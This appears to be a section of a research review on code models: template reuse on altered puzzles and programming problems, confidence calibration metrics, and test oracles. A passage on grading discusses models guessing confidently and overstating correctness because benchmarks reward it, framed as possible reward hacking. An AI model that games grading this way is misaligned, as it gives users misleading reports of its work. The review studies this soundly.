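Other figures conflict too. GPT-4o solves 50.0% of the altered problems in one table and 72.7% in another, where it also solves 72.7% of the originals. Adding updates is the hardest change for GPT-4o in one breakdown and the easiest for the five older models in another. The paper describes a main set of 420 problems, but the team fully checked the five older models on only 11 and tested the two newest on 52. Some comparisons use only two to four problems. Eleven problems with five samples each yield 55 submissions, so the 400 failures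 the team sorted by hand must come from a larger run.

The newest models' scores fell by 30 percentage points or more, which is large enough to be credible despite some of these limitations. With 52 problems, the sampling error on a score near 56% is about 14 points either way. The TrapRates and the finer breakdowns are much less reliable.

### The same mistake in riddles and mathematics

Altered puzzles show the mechanism more clearly, because solving them takes no programming skill. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles by changing a few words. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four different people.

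Nine models answered each version ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% to 34.6% and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. According to the paper, no model used extended reasoning, but only Qwen3.5 had it explicitly switched off. The others ran at their default settings, so any model that reasons by default would have done so.

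Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, turned 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with different answers. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals, but on the variants OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely they are to collide head-on. The intended answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4, which is correct for the well-known version where each ant chooses its own direction. The wording is odd enough that a careful person might also think it was a mistake.

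The study attributes a 30-point gain in OpenAI's models to "thinking", but it compares o3 with GPT-4o, which differ in much more than reasoning. A stricter prompt that banned memorised solutions and unstated assumptions raised five open models' scores by only 5 to 10 points.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the better comparison in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* because they ran four models with reasoning on and off. Their test set has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems, including 34 from the AIME, an American school competition.

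| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME variants, off | AIME variants, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

The Qwen models did much worse when they reasoned, even though most of their answers began by taking the new condition into account. Jang and colleagues had another model check the opening paragraphs of each answer for this. On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B took the condition into account in 84% of its answers without reasoning and 96% with it. Of those answers, 74% ended correctly without reasoning, but only 38% did with it. In one puzzle, based on the rabbits that produce the Fibonacci numbers, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning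 model rejected that reading as trivial, assumed that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results. The paper prints six of the altered mathematics problems with their solutions, and three are faulty. One answer key includes x = −1 as a solution to an equation where that value makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84 under the interpretation used in the key. In a third problem, the task is to find the least value of a sum that has no least value. A model that reasons longer is more likely to find the better answer or conclude that the question contains an error, and the scoring would count either as a failure.

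### Frequency, habit or difficulty

The simplest explanation of template reuse is that a model has seen the old solution many times and recalls it when a new problem looks similar. The best evidence for this is a memory test by Fascendini and colleagues, who gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Each standard deviation of better recall raised the odds of solving that riddle by 43% and lowered the odds of solving its altered version by 24%. Difficulty can't easily explain why remembering a riddle well would make an easier version of it harder to solve.

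The paper considers the objection that the models' behaviour is reasonable statistical inference, since nearly everything that looks like a riddle does contain a trick. It replies that the models still fail to check whether the one they are given does. The two descriptions are compatible because, in the Bayesian terms above, the model starts with sensible odds but gives too little weight to the words that should overturn them.

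AlgoBench gives this explanation limited support. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the original problems from 2020 but only 63.8% of those from 2024, which suggests that exposure helped with the older ones. If remembering a particular problem also caused the trap, GPT-4o should have done worse on variants of old problems than on variants of recent ones, but it scored 44.2% on the former and 40.7% on the latter. Wording closer to the source was not associated with more reuse either, as its correlation with TrapRate was slightly negative (−0.31) and not statistically significant. In programming, the trigger may therefore be a general type of problem more than any specific text. However, the years and types of change also differ in difficulty, which could hide an effect.

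Jang and colleagues suspect that reasoning training entrenches familiar methods. Their comparison of models with reasoning on and off supports this for the two Qwen models and, on the puzzles, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on the AIME variants rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. Models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-7B through reasoning training also did worse on the variants than an ordinary instruction-tuned version.

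Other results don't fit a general rule that reasoning makes reuse worse. Two reasoning models built on the larger Qwen2.5-32B beat their starting model on the AIME variants. OpenAI's o4-mini did somewhat better at medium or high reasoning effort than at low. In AlgoBench, asking the two newest models to reason first helped them considerably. The way the researchers changed the problems may explain part of the difference. Many of the altered puzzles have a simpler answer than the original, so a model can go wrong by continuing to look for something clever. AlgoBench problems usually require a harder algorithm, so extra reasoning helps.

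Plain difficulty is a third possible explanation, and a serious one for code. For *AlgBench*, a different benchmark despite the similar name, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had experienced contest programmers write over 3,000 new problems. Each requires one of 27 algorithms, and none is adapted from an earlier problem whose solution a model could reuse. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92% of the problems that need no optimisation, 69% of those suited to locally optimal methods such as greedy rules, and 49% of those that need global methods such as dynamic programming. Altering a problem so that it needs dynamic programming instead of a greedy rule would therefore lower scores even if the alteration did not mislead the model into using the greedy rule.

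Sun and colleagues also found that, on problems that needed global methods, models often started with the right algorithm but abandoned it partway through, which is the opposite of stubbornness.

Two details in AlgoBench help separate difficulty from reuse. One prompt named both the required algorithm and the forbidden one, which should remove any doubt about which to choose, yet GPT-4o-mini solved only 67.2% of the problems at the first attempt. Much of the failure on the remaining third must come from difficulty in carrying out the algorithm. Difficulty alone can't easily explain the programs that used the source algorithm, unless the model chose a method it could write because it couldn't write the right one.

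For riddles, frequency is the best-supported of the three explanations, since people found the altered versions easier and better recall made the models worse at them. Reasoning strengthened this tendency in some models from 2025. For programming, the evidence shows that models reuse old algorithms but does not establish how much of the lost accuracy this causes. AlgoBench compares each altered problem with an easier original. It would be better to compare the altered problem with a new one that needs the same algorithm but resembles nothing well known, which none of these studies does.

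These studies also don't cover the newest models. The most recent they tested are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 86% on the altered riddles shows that a model can reproduce the originals very well and still detect when the trick is gone. Nobody has reported whether it does as well on altered programming problems.

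## How confidence in generated code is measured and why it misleads

If a model's confidence fell whenever it reused an old algorithm, users could set the doubtful programs aside, and the reuse would do less harm. Whether it falls depends partly on what the confidence figure measures.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens as it wrote them. Their product shrinks as a program gets longer, so a common choice is the geometric mean:

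$$c_{\text{token}}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)^{1/N}$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities measures how predictable the text is. It can fall when the model splits probability between two variable names, which makes no difference to the result, and stay high when the model splits it between two algorithms. Suppose a model generates a 100-token program, giving 99 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the token that commits the program to sorting by ratio a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.98, even though the model had only an even chance of choosing that algorithm.

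Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how likely its program is to be correct. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked for it in a separate request after the code was finished, as a number between 0 and 1 with a reason. A related measure is the probability of the token "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the program is correct. Since the model now has the whole program in its context, it could in principle trace the greedy knapsack function on an input and find that it returns 160 where 220 is possible. But the model reviews the program using the same learned associations it used to write it. If those favour the ratio rule for anything that resembles a knapsack problem, they probably favour it during review too.

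Neither measure involves running the program. They also cannot reflect facts missing from both the prompt and the training data, such as which version of a library the user has installed.

Models are mediocre judges of their own code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open-weight models answer Yes or No on whether programs they had written were correct. Qwen3-Coder-30B accepted 72% of its programs for BigCodeBench, a set of practical tasks that call libraries, although only 40% passed the tests. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b instead underestimated its programs, accepting 45% when 80% passed. That model normally reasons before it answers, but the set-up prevented this, which made its judgments somewhat less accurate.

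### Calibration, ranking and a worked example

Confidence is calibrated if, among all programs with confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Research on this property in code models goes back at least to *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024). The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ programs into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each:

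$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. A forecaster who predicts that every program is correct with probability $r$, the overall success rate, gets a Brier score of $r(1-r)$, so researchers often report a skill score, which is the proportion by which a method improves on that baseline.

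AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well confidence ranks programs by correctness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random confidence scores would give an expected AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence value would leave it unchanged but make a calibrated model underconfident.

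Here is an invented example. A model writes 100 programs in a familiar domain with confidence 0.9, and 85 are right. It writes another 100 in an unfamiliar domain with confidence 0.8, and 20 are right. The calibration error is

$$\frac{100}{200}\,|0.85-0.9|+\frac{100}{200}\,|0.20-0.8|=0.025+0.300=0.325$$

The Brier score is also 0.325, by coincidence. A user who accepts every program with confidence above 0.7 accepts all 200, and 95 of them are wrong. The first row of this table uses the model's own confidence, and the other rows show the results of replacing it.

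| Confidence (familiar, unfamiliar) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong programs accepted above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.83 | 95 |
| 0.525, 0.525 | 0 | 0.249 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.85, 0.20 | 0 | 0.144 | 0.83 | 15 |

The model's own figures rank the programs well but score worse than the forecast in the second row. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it accepts no programs and does not distinguish between them. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, warn about this pattern, which they call bucket collapse, and therefore report skill scores alongside ECE.

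The AUROC of 0.83 also makes the model look better than it is, because it comes entirely from telling the two domains apart. Within either domain, every program has the same score. Campos and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. When they trained predictors of correctness on programs in one language and tested them on another, AUROC was 0.67–0.81 over all programs but only 0.58–0.64 among programs for the same problem. Such scores are more useful for deciding which problems need checking than for picking the right program out of ten attempts.

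### The Dunning-Kruger study

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) looks for the same pattern in six models: GPT-4o, o1, Mistral 7B, Phi-3, Phi-4 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The models answered multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages, with 1,000 questions for most languages and 90 for Ceylon, the smallest set.

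The study measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. For relative confidence, the model chose which of two questions it was more confident of answering correctly. The study used the chess rating system Elo and a similar system, TrueSkill, to turn these choices into a score for each question, then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. Overconfidence was the average confidence minus the share of correct answers.

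As expected, the graphs show that Mistral's and Phi-3's confidence exceeded their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Within a model, overconfidence was greater in languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python and JavaScript.

One objection is that the pattern follows from the subtraction. Write $A$ for accuracy in a language and suppose that confidence is $a+bA$. Then

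$$\text{overconfidence}=a+bA-A=a-(1-b)A$$

A model that reported 0.8 confidence for every language would have $b=0$, and its overconfidence would rise by one point for each point its accuracy fell, without any failure specific to its weak languages. Chance adds to the effect, because a lucky set of questions raises measured accuracy and lowers measured overconfidence by the same amount. With 1,000 questions, though, chance accounts for at most about 3 percentage points, and even for Ceylon only about 10. The study acknowledges the wider debate about regression to the mean and does not rule out a purely statistical explanation.

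The objection rules out the psychological reading, but the practical problem remains. A calibrated model would have $b=1$, meaning its confidence would fall as much as its accuracy. Greater overconfidence where accuracy is low means that confidence doesn't fall enough, which is sufficient to mislead a user. The quantity of interest is $b$ itself.

The study doesn't report $b$. Its tables instead correlate accuracy with absolute minus relative confidence, which doesn't measure overconfidence. The rank correlation is positive, at 0.775, and the study describes this as greater overestimation in models and languages with *higher* performance, the reverse of its headline claim. The rows for 37 languages and for six models are also identical, including the p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. With six models, a rank correlation of 0.775 would have a p-value of about 0.07, so at least one row must be wrong.

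Rescaling also means that a relative score of 0.5 no longer represents an even chance of being right, and the average may land near the middle of the scale for any model. Comparing that average with accuracy would make weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident, which is what the study reports for relative confidence. A smaller check on code generation in eight languages found a somewhat weaker correlation of the same kind (0.734). The graphs of absolute confidence remain the study's best evidence, but they come without figures for the gap between confidence and accuracy.

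The verdicts that Campos and colleagues collected offer another way to look at $b$. On the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, gpt-oss passed the tests with 77%, 68% and 60% of its programs and accepted 38%, 35% and 39% of them. It was underconfident in all three languages, but its acceptance rate barely changed while its accuracy fell by 17 points from Python to Java. Qwen3-Coder's acceptance rate fell from 44% in Python to 33% in C++, while its pass rate fell from 42% to 24%. None of these languages is rare, so the comparison shows only that a model's acceptance rate can fall less than its accuracy.

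### Confidence about function and security

Siddiq and colleagues asked three models to write programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. They took 20 samples per task at each of six temperatures, for a total of 12,000 programs per model. They asked separately how likely each program was to work and how likely it was to be secure, then ran functional tests and attacks. In a second experiment, they asked the models to patch 125 known vulnerabilities in real C, Java, PHP and Python repositories.

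Each cell of this table shows accuracy, the share of programs that were right, followed by mean confidence. The paper reports accuracy and the average amount by which confidence exceeded it, and mean confidence is the sum of the two.

| Model | Works, single file | Secure, single file | Secure, repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36%, 0.92 | 14%, 0.54 | 16%, 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54%, 0.97 | 17%, 0.24 | 11%, 0.83 |
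| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14%, 0.91 | 6%, 0.26 | 7%, 0.79 |

The column on whether programs worked is the most relevant to semantic errors. The models' accuracy differed by 40 points, but their confidence differed by about 6. Calibration error ranged from about 0.42 for Gemini to 0.78 for Qwen. Siddiq and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a model can't see problems such as missing imports or the test harness's assumptions while writing code.

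They conclude that models judge security better than function, but the comparison isn't quite fair. They asked the model to judge security assuming that the program passed its functional tests, then counted every program that failed those tests as insecure. A model that answered the question perfectly would therefore look overconfident. Excluding the programs that failed reduced the security calibration error by 31–39%, which fits this explanation, but it also removed 46–86% of the output.

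In the repository experiment, the share of secure results changed by no more than about 5 points, while mean confidence rose by 0.3 to 0.6. Another of the paper's tables implies higher confidence on single files, between 0.41 and 0.60, which makes the rise smaller but doesn't remove it. Overconfidence grew because confidence rose, not because accuracy fell, so the arithmetic objection to the Dunning-Kruger study can't explain it. The change of task may explain it. The models had just been given a description of a vulnerability and told to fix it, so their confidence that the patch was secure amounts to confidence that they had followed the instruction. Siddiq and colleagues also attribute 45–82% of the increase in calibration error to patches that didn't build, which were counted as insecure.

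Token probabilities did worst of all. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on single files, their calibration error as a measure of security was about 0.8, because nearly every program scored above 0.8 and few were secure. The best-looking usable result came from a prompt that had GPT-4o-mini list possible weaknesses before giving a number. At the highest temperature this cut the calibration error to about 0.07. But the Brier score was 0.12, and always answering with the overall rate of 12.2% would have scored 0.107. The prompt had mostly taught the model to give low numbers. (Another method reached an error of almost zero, but it took its confidence from the test results themselves.)

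The study's False Trust rate is the share of *all* programs that were insecure and had a security confidence of at least 0.8. It averaged 34% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 14% of the model's programs were secure, so even if all of those had high confidence, about 71% of its high-confidence programs were insecure, not about a third as Siddiq and colleagues describe.

### Confidence in single lines

Gros and Devanbu point out that several earlier studies assigned a single probability to a model's entire output, which is little help to someone reviewing a long program. They wanted a probability for each line and token. They had GPT-4o and a small Qwen model write functions, prompted stronger models for the smallest patch that would make each failed function pass its tests, and marked the lines the patch changed. Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states (the numbers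 it computes as it processes text), to predict which lines would need changing.

Probes on a small model achieved a skill score of about 0.2, meaning a squared error about 20% lower than the lazy forecast's, even on code from far larger models. Such probes suit errors that sit in one place, such as a comparison that should be `>=`. A wrong algorithm is harder to localise. For GPT-4o's failures on the short functions of HumanEval+, the model-written patches changed 16% of the tokens, but on LiveCodeBench they changed 46%. Each line of the greedy knapsack program does its job properly, so a reviewer looking for one suspicious line wouldn't find it.

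### Does grading reward confident guessing?

The best-known explanation of overconfident errors comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI.

1. Basic training fits a model to the distribution of its training text. If the model systematically gave too much or too little weight to the strings it rates as likely, a simple rescaling would reduce its training loss, so a well-fitted model should be roughly calibrated in this limited sense.
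2. A model that is calibrated in this sense and can't distinguish valid statements from plausible errors will produce errors, even if its training text contained none.
3. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else.
4. Under such grading, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.
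5. Developers optimise their models for these benchmarks, so the models go on guessing.

The second premise rests on a theorem. In its simplest form,

$$\text{err}\ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid?") is the error rate when someone uses the model's probabilities to separate valid texts from random errors in an equal mix of the two. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and $\delta$ is the calibration gap from the first premise. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

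Function names in a rare library are arbitrary, much like birthdays, so nobody can work them out, whereas the right algorithm for the knapsack problem follows from the problem. Kalai and colleagues also categorize errors that don't involve arbitrary facts, including those that arise when a model fits a concept poorly or a prompt is unlike the training data, but they don't derive a prediction for these errors as simple as the one about birthdays.

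The third and fourth premises apply directly to code. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine use binary grading, including SWE-bench, which runs unit tests on software patches. Pass@k works the same way. In the invented example, a program from the unfamiliar domain has a 20% chance of being right, so submitting it earns 0.2 points on average and declining earns nothing. Their remedy is to announce a confidence target $t$ in the prompt and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is then

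$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p>t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and submitting the unfamiliar program would cost 2.2 points on average.

A model could submit a program, add that it is probably wrong, and get the same score from the unit tests. Binary grading therefore explains why models rarely decline a task, but not why they would say 0.9 when asked for their confidence. Human feedback may explain this by rewarding the appearance of certainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers and that reward models learn this preference. Kalai and colleagues reprint a graph from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Either binary grading or human feedback could account for that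 change.

Kalai and colleagues also don't test their argument with an experiment. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both capability (the model can't retrieve the fact) and incentive (it gains by answering anyway) but don't separate the two empirically. Nor do they show that a model trained under the grading they propose would behave better.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that rewarding abstention would only teach a model to produce "I don't know" in contexts that resemble those where it was rewarded, because the model has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a model's hidden states contain some information about whether its code is correct. Campos and colleagues trained probes on hidden states and tested them on programs in the same language. The probes ranked correct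 programs above incorrect ones with an average AUROC of 0.88 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.86 for gpt-oss. When the language changed, the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.69, so the objection is stronger for unfamiliar code.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a more radical position, that no computable model can be free of hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to the rest. Such a system would make no errors, but it would be of little use for programming.

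### Recalibration and deferral

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence without changing the model, using examples whose correctness is known. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant. Platt scaling passes a score $u$ through an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-(au+b)})$, with fitted values for $a$ and $b$. Isotonic regression fits a curve of any shape that never decreases.

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *When to Answer and When to Defer*, tested such methods on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, and added a version of Platt scaling that penalises confident errors more heavily. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

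| Method | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | CodeLlama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.223, 0.273 | 0.108, 0.220 |
| Platt scaling | 0.103, 0.224 | 0.062, 0.248 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.143, 0.216 | 0.054, 0.215 |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 0.072, 0.162 | 0.045, 0.172 |

Every method lowered the calibration error on these familiar tasks, but ordinary Platt scaling made CodeLlama's Brier score worse. The weighted version's lead is also surprising, because isotonic regression can fit any rising S-shaped curve and should perform nearly as well given the same scores and enough data. The results are preliminary and cover two old, small models.

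These confidence measures are meant for deferral, in which a system accepts the programs with the highest confidence and sends the rest to a person or a slower check. With the weighted method, accepting the top 80% of programs by confidence gave an accuracy above 70%. The paper doesn't give the accuracy without deferral, so it's unclear how much deferral contributed.

Better calibration may not improve deferral. If a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the same programs make up the top 80%. Such a correction helps only users who work with a fixed threshold. In the last row of the invented example, calibrating the scores without changing their order reduced the number of wrong programs accepted from 95 to 15. In *Beyond Confidence*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 13 uncertainty signals and three recalibration methods on seven models that classify code as vulnerable or defective.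 Recalibration often improved the calibration scores but didn't consistently improve decisions about what to accept, and some confident errors remained. ECE averages over all predictions, including many that a cautious system would never accept, so it can improve even when the accepted predictions are no safer. These models classified code rather than writing it, but corrections that preserve the order of scores have the same limitation in both tasks.

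### When the domain changes

A recalibration curve maps each confidence score to the accuracy observed in the data used to fit it. Suppose someone fits the curve only on the familiar programs in the invented example, which scored 0.9 but were correct 85% of the time. A correction of that size would lower the unfamiliar programs' score from 0.8 to about 0.75. That is still above the threshold of 0.7, so all 95 wrong programs would pass.

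Evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. Campos and colleagues measured ranking under a change of language or benchmark, but not calibration. The probability of "Yes", which needs almost no fitting, ranked Qwen3-Coder's programs with an AUROC of 0.76 both before and after a change of language. Trained probes ranked programs better before the change but lost more afterward, and for gpt-oss they ended level with the simple measure. Probes that predicted whether the model's own verdict was right did no better than chance when moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. Gros and Devanbu found that a probe trained only on code showed some ability to find errors in ordinary prose, but only after they rescaled its probabilities for the new material, so its ranking had partly transferred without its calibration.

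Results outside programming are mixed. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted its methods on one group of natural languages and tested them on another. Its main method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant built on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when fitted on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of trivia questions and tested them on another. The best method had an average error of 0.067, while label smoothing, a standard technique for reducing overconfidence, had errors of up to 1.0, the worst possible value.

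None of these studies fits a correction on programs in common languages and then reports the calibration error in rare ones, which is the case that matters here. Until one does, it is safer to check a few programs from the new domain. In the invented example, checking 50 unfamiliar programs would show that those given a confidence of 0.8 are correct about 20% of the time, give or take 11 points. This works only if the checker can reliably tell which programs are correct.

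## Why tests and reviewers miss these errors

A test needs an expected result as well as an input. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for any way of deciding whether an output is right. Many programs lack an oracle that is both reliable and easy to use, which is known as the test oracle problem. People often ask for a program because they can't work out the answers themselves, and in an unfamiliar domain they may not recognise a wrong answer.

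With the three knapsack items, capacity 30 is a natural first test. The two lighter items fill the knapsack exactly, so the answer is easy to work out by hand, and the greedy program passes. A test at capacity 50 exposes the fault only if the tester expects the correct answer, 220. A tester who computes the expected value by the same ratio rule gets 160, and the program passes.

Common measures of test quality don't reveal the gap. The single test at capacity 30 executes every line of the greedy program. It also does well in mutation testing, which introduces small faults into a program and counts how many the tests catch. Changing `<=` to `<` makes the program return 60, and sorting by value instead of ratio makes it return 120, so the test catches both. But mutation testing measures only whether tests detect changes to the program, so it doesn't reveal the error that was already in the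 original.

### The chance that random tests hit a fault

Suppose a program is wrong on a share $q$ of the inputs that a tester might draw. One random test misses the fault with probability $1-q$, and $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance that at least one test hits the fault is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=0.001$ and $n=100$, this is about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% takes about 3,000 tests.

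The value of $q$ depends on both the program and how the tester draws inputs. With the three items, the greedy program is wrong at capacities 20–29 and 40–59, 30 whole numbers in all. At 60 or above, all three items fit, so it makes no errors. If a generator draws capacities evenly from 1 to 30,000, $q$ is exactly 0.001. If it draws them from 1 to 60, $q$ is 0.5, and ten tests are almost certain to reveal the fault. A borrowed algorithm tends to fail where constraints compete, as they do when a knapsack holds some of the items but not all, and inputs drawn from a wide range seldom meet that condition.

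The formula also assumes that the oracle detects every wrong output. If it detects only a share $d$ of them, $q$ becomes $qd$. For a tester who trusts the ratio rule, $d$ is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the error.

### Tests that need no known answer

One way around the oracle problem is to compare the program with a slower one that is simple enough to trust. For the knapsack, that means trying every subset of the items:

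```python
from itertools import combinations

def knapsack_brute(items, capacity):
    return max(sum(v for v, w in chosen)
               for r in range(len(items) + 1)
               for chosen in combinations(items, r)
               if sum(w for v, w in chosen) <= capacity)
```

The number of subsets doubles with each extra item, so this works only on small inputs. But a small random knapsack problem is often enough to make the greedy rule fail.

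Property-based testing doesn't use expected values. The tester states a rule that every correct program must obey, and software generates inputs that might break it. For example, offering one more item can never lower the best value. At capacity 50, the greedy program returns 220 for the two heavier items alone but 160 when the lightest is added. The drop proves that the program is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right answer.

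Some other true properties would not expose the error. For example, a larger capacity can't lower the best value, but the greedy program satisfies this property on every input. This is because when extra room first changes one of its choices, the program adds an item worth more than anything it could have fitted into the smaller space.

In adversarial testing, the tester asks what the program ignores and builds an input around it. The greedy program ignores leftover space, an error that *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) uses as an example. One item is worth 8 and weighs 7, three others are worth 3 and weigh 3 each, and the weight limit is 9. The greedy rule takes the first item and stops at 8, but the other three fit together and are worth 9.

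### REFUTE

Sinha and colleagues built the REFUTE benchmark to test whether models can find such inputs. It contains 324 incorrect programs that people submitted to contests on the site Codeforces in 2024 and early 2025. Given the problem and a faulty program, the model writes a script that prints an input. The model succeeds if the input is valid and the faulty program's output differs from that of a correct solution.

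The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, succeeded on 8.6% of the programs with a plain prompt and 8.9% with worked examples. Letting it run code did not help, and showing it the correct solution raised the figure only to 9.3%. The researchers estimated from the model's contest rating that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems from scratch. They conclude that finding the flaw in a subtly wrong solution can be harder than solving the problem.

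The two figures aren't quite comparable. The researchers favoured faulty programs that had passed many tests (the median was 17), and they discarded 58 of 403 candidates because random inputs made them fail within a minute. The 48.7% is also estimated rather than measured.

A further experiment shows how much of the difficulty comes from the oracle. The researchers asked models to write a random input generator and a brute-force solution, then search for an input on which the brute-force solution and the faulty program disagreed. On average, 35% of attempts ended with a false counterexample, and in 86% of those the brute-force solution was wrong. When DeepSeek-V3 could compare the faulty program against the correct solution instead, its success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) describes the same bottleneck in methods that have a model write its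 own reference solution before writing tests.

Newer agents do much better on a related, easier task. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a contest problem and one correct solution and asked them to build test suites without seeing any faulty program. They then ran up to 50 inputs from each suite on 26,682 programs that the Japanese contest site AtCoder had rejected. The agents' tests caught 92–93% of the programs, close to the 93.6% that the official tests caught when rerun. The same number of random inputs caught about 83%, so random testing is good at finding ordinary bugs, and the agents' advantage is in finding the bugs it misses. But the agents started with a correct solution, which someone working in an unfamiliar domain usually doesn't have.

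### Weak test suites

Benchmark tests have accepted wrong programs for years. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds test inputs written by a model and mutates them to produce many more. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that the extra tests for HumanEval lowered the measured pass@k of 14 models by up to 15%. *OJBench* (2025) found that the scores of every model it tested, including stronger models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also fell as the number of tests grew.

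A larger set of tests isn't always more accurate, though. A version of *CodeContests+* (2025) with a quarter as many tests as the older CodeContests collection separated correct from incorrect programs more accurately, partly because many of the older tests were wrong.

Professional contest suites also have gaps. Xie and colleagues ran their agents' tests on 20,375 programs that AtCoder had accepted. One agent's tests found errors in 589 of them (2.9%), and the tests from all five agents together found errors in 906. People wrote these programs, so the gaps aren't specific to generated code.

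The audit shows that a test oracle can be unreliable even when experts supply it. The expected outputs came from eight accepted solutions that agreed with one another. When the researchers checked against a larger pool of accepted programs, they had to withdraw 125 claims that a program was wrong, because most of the pool agreed with the program in question. Nearly all of the withdrawn claims came from a single problem.

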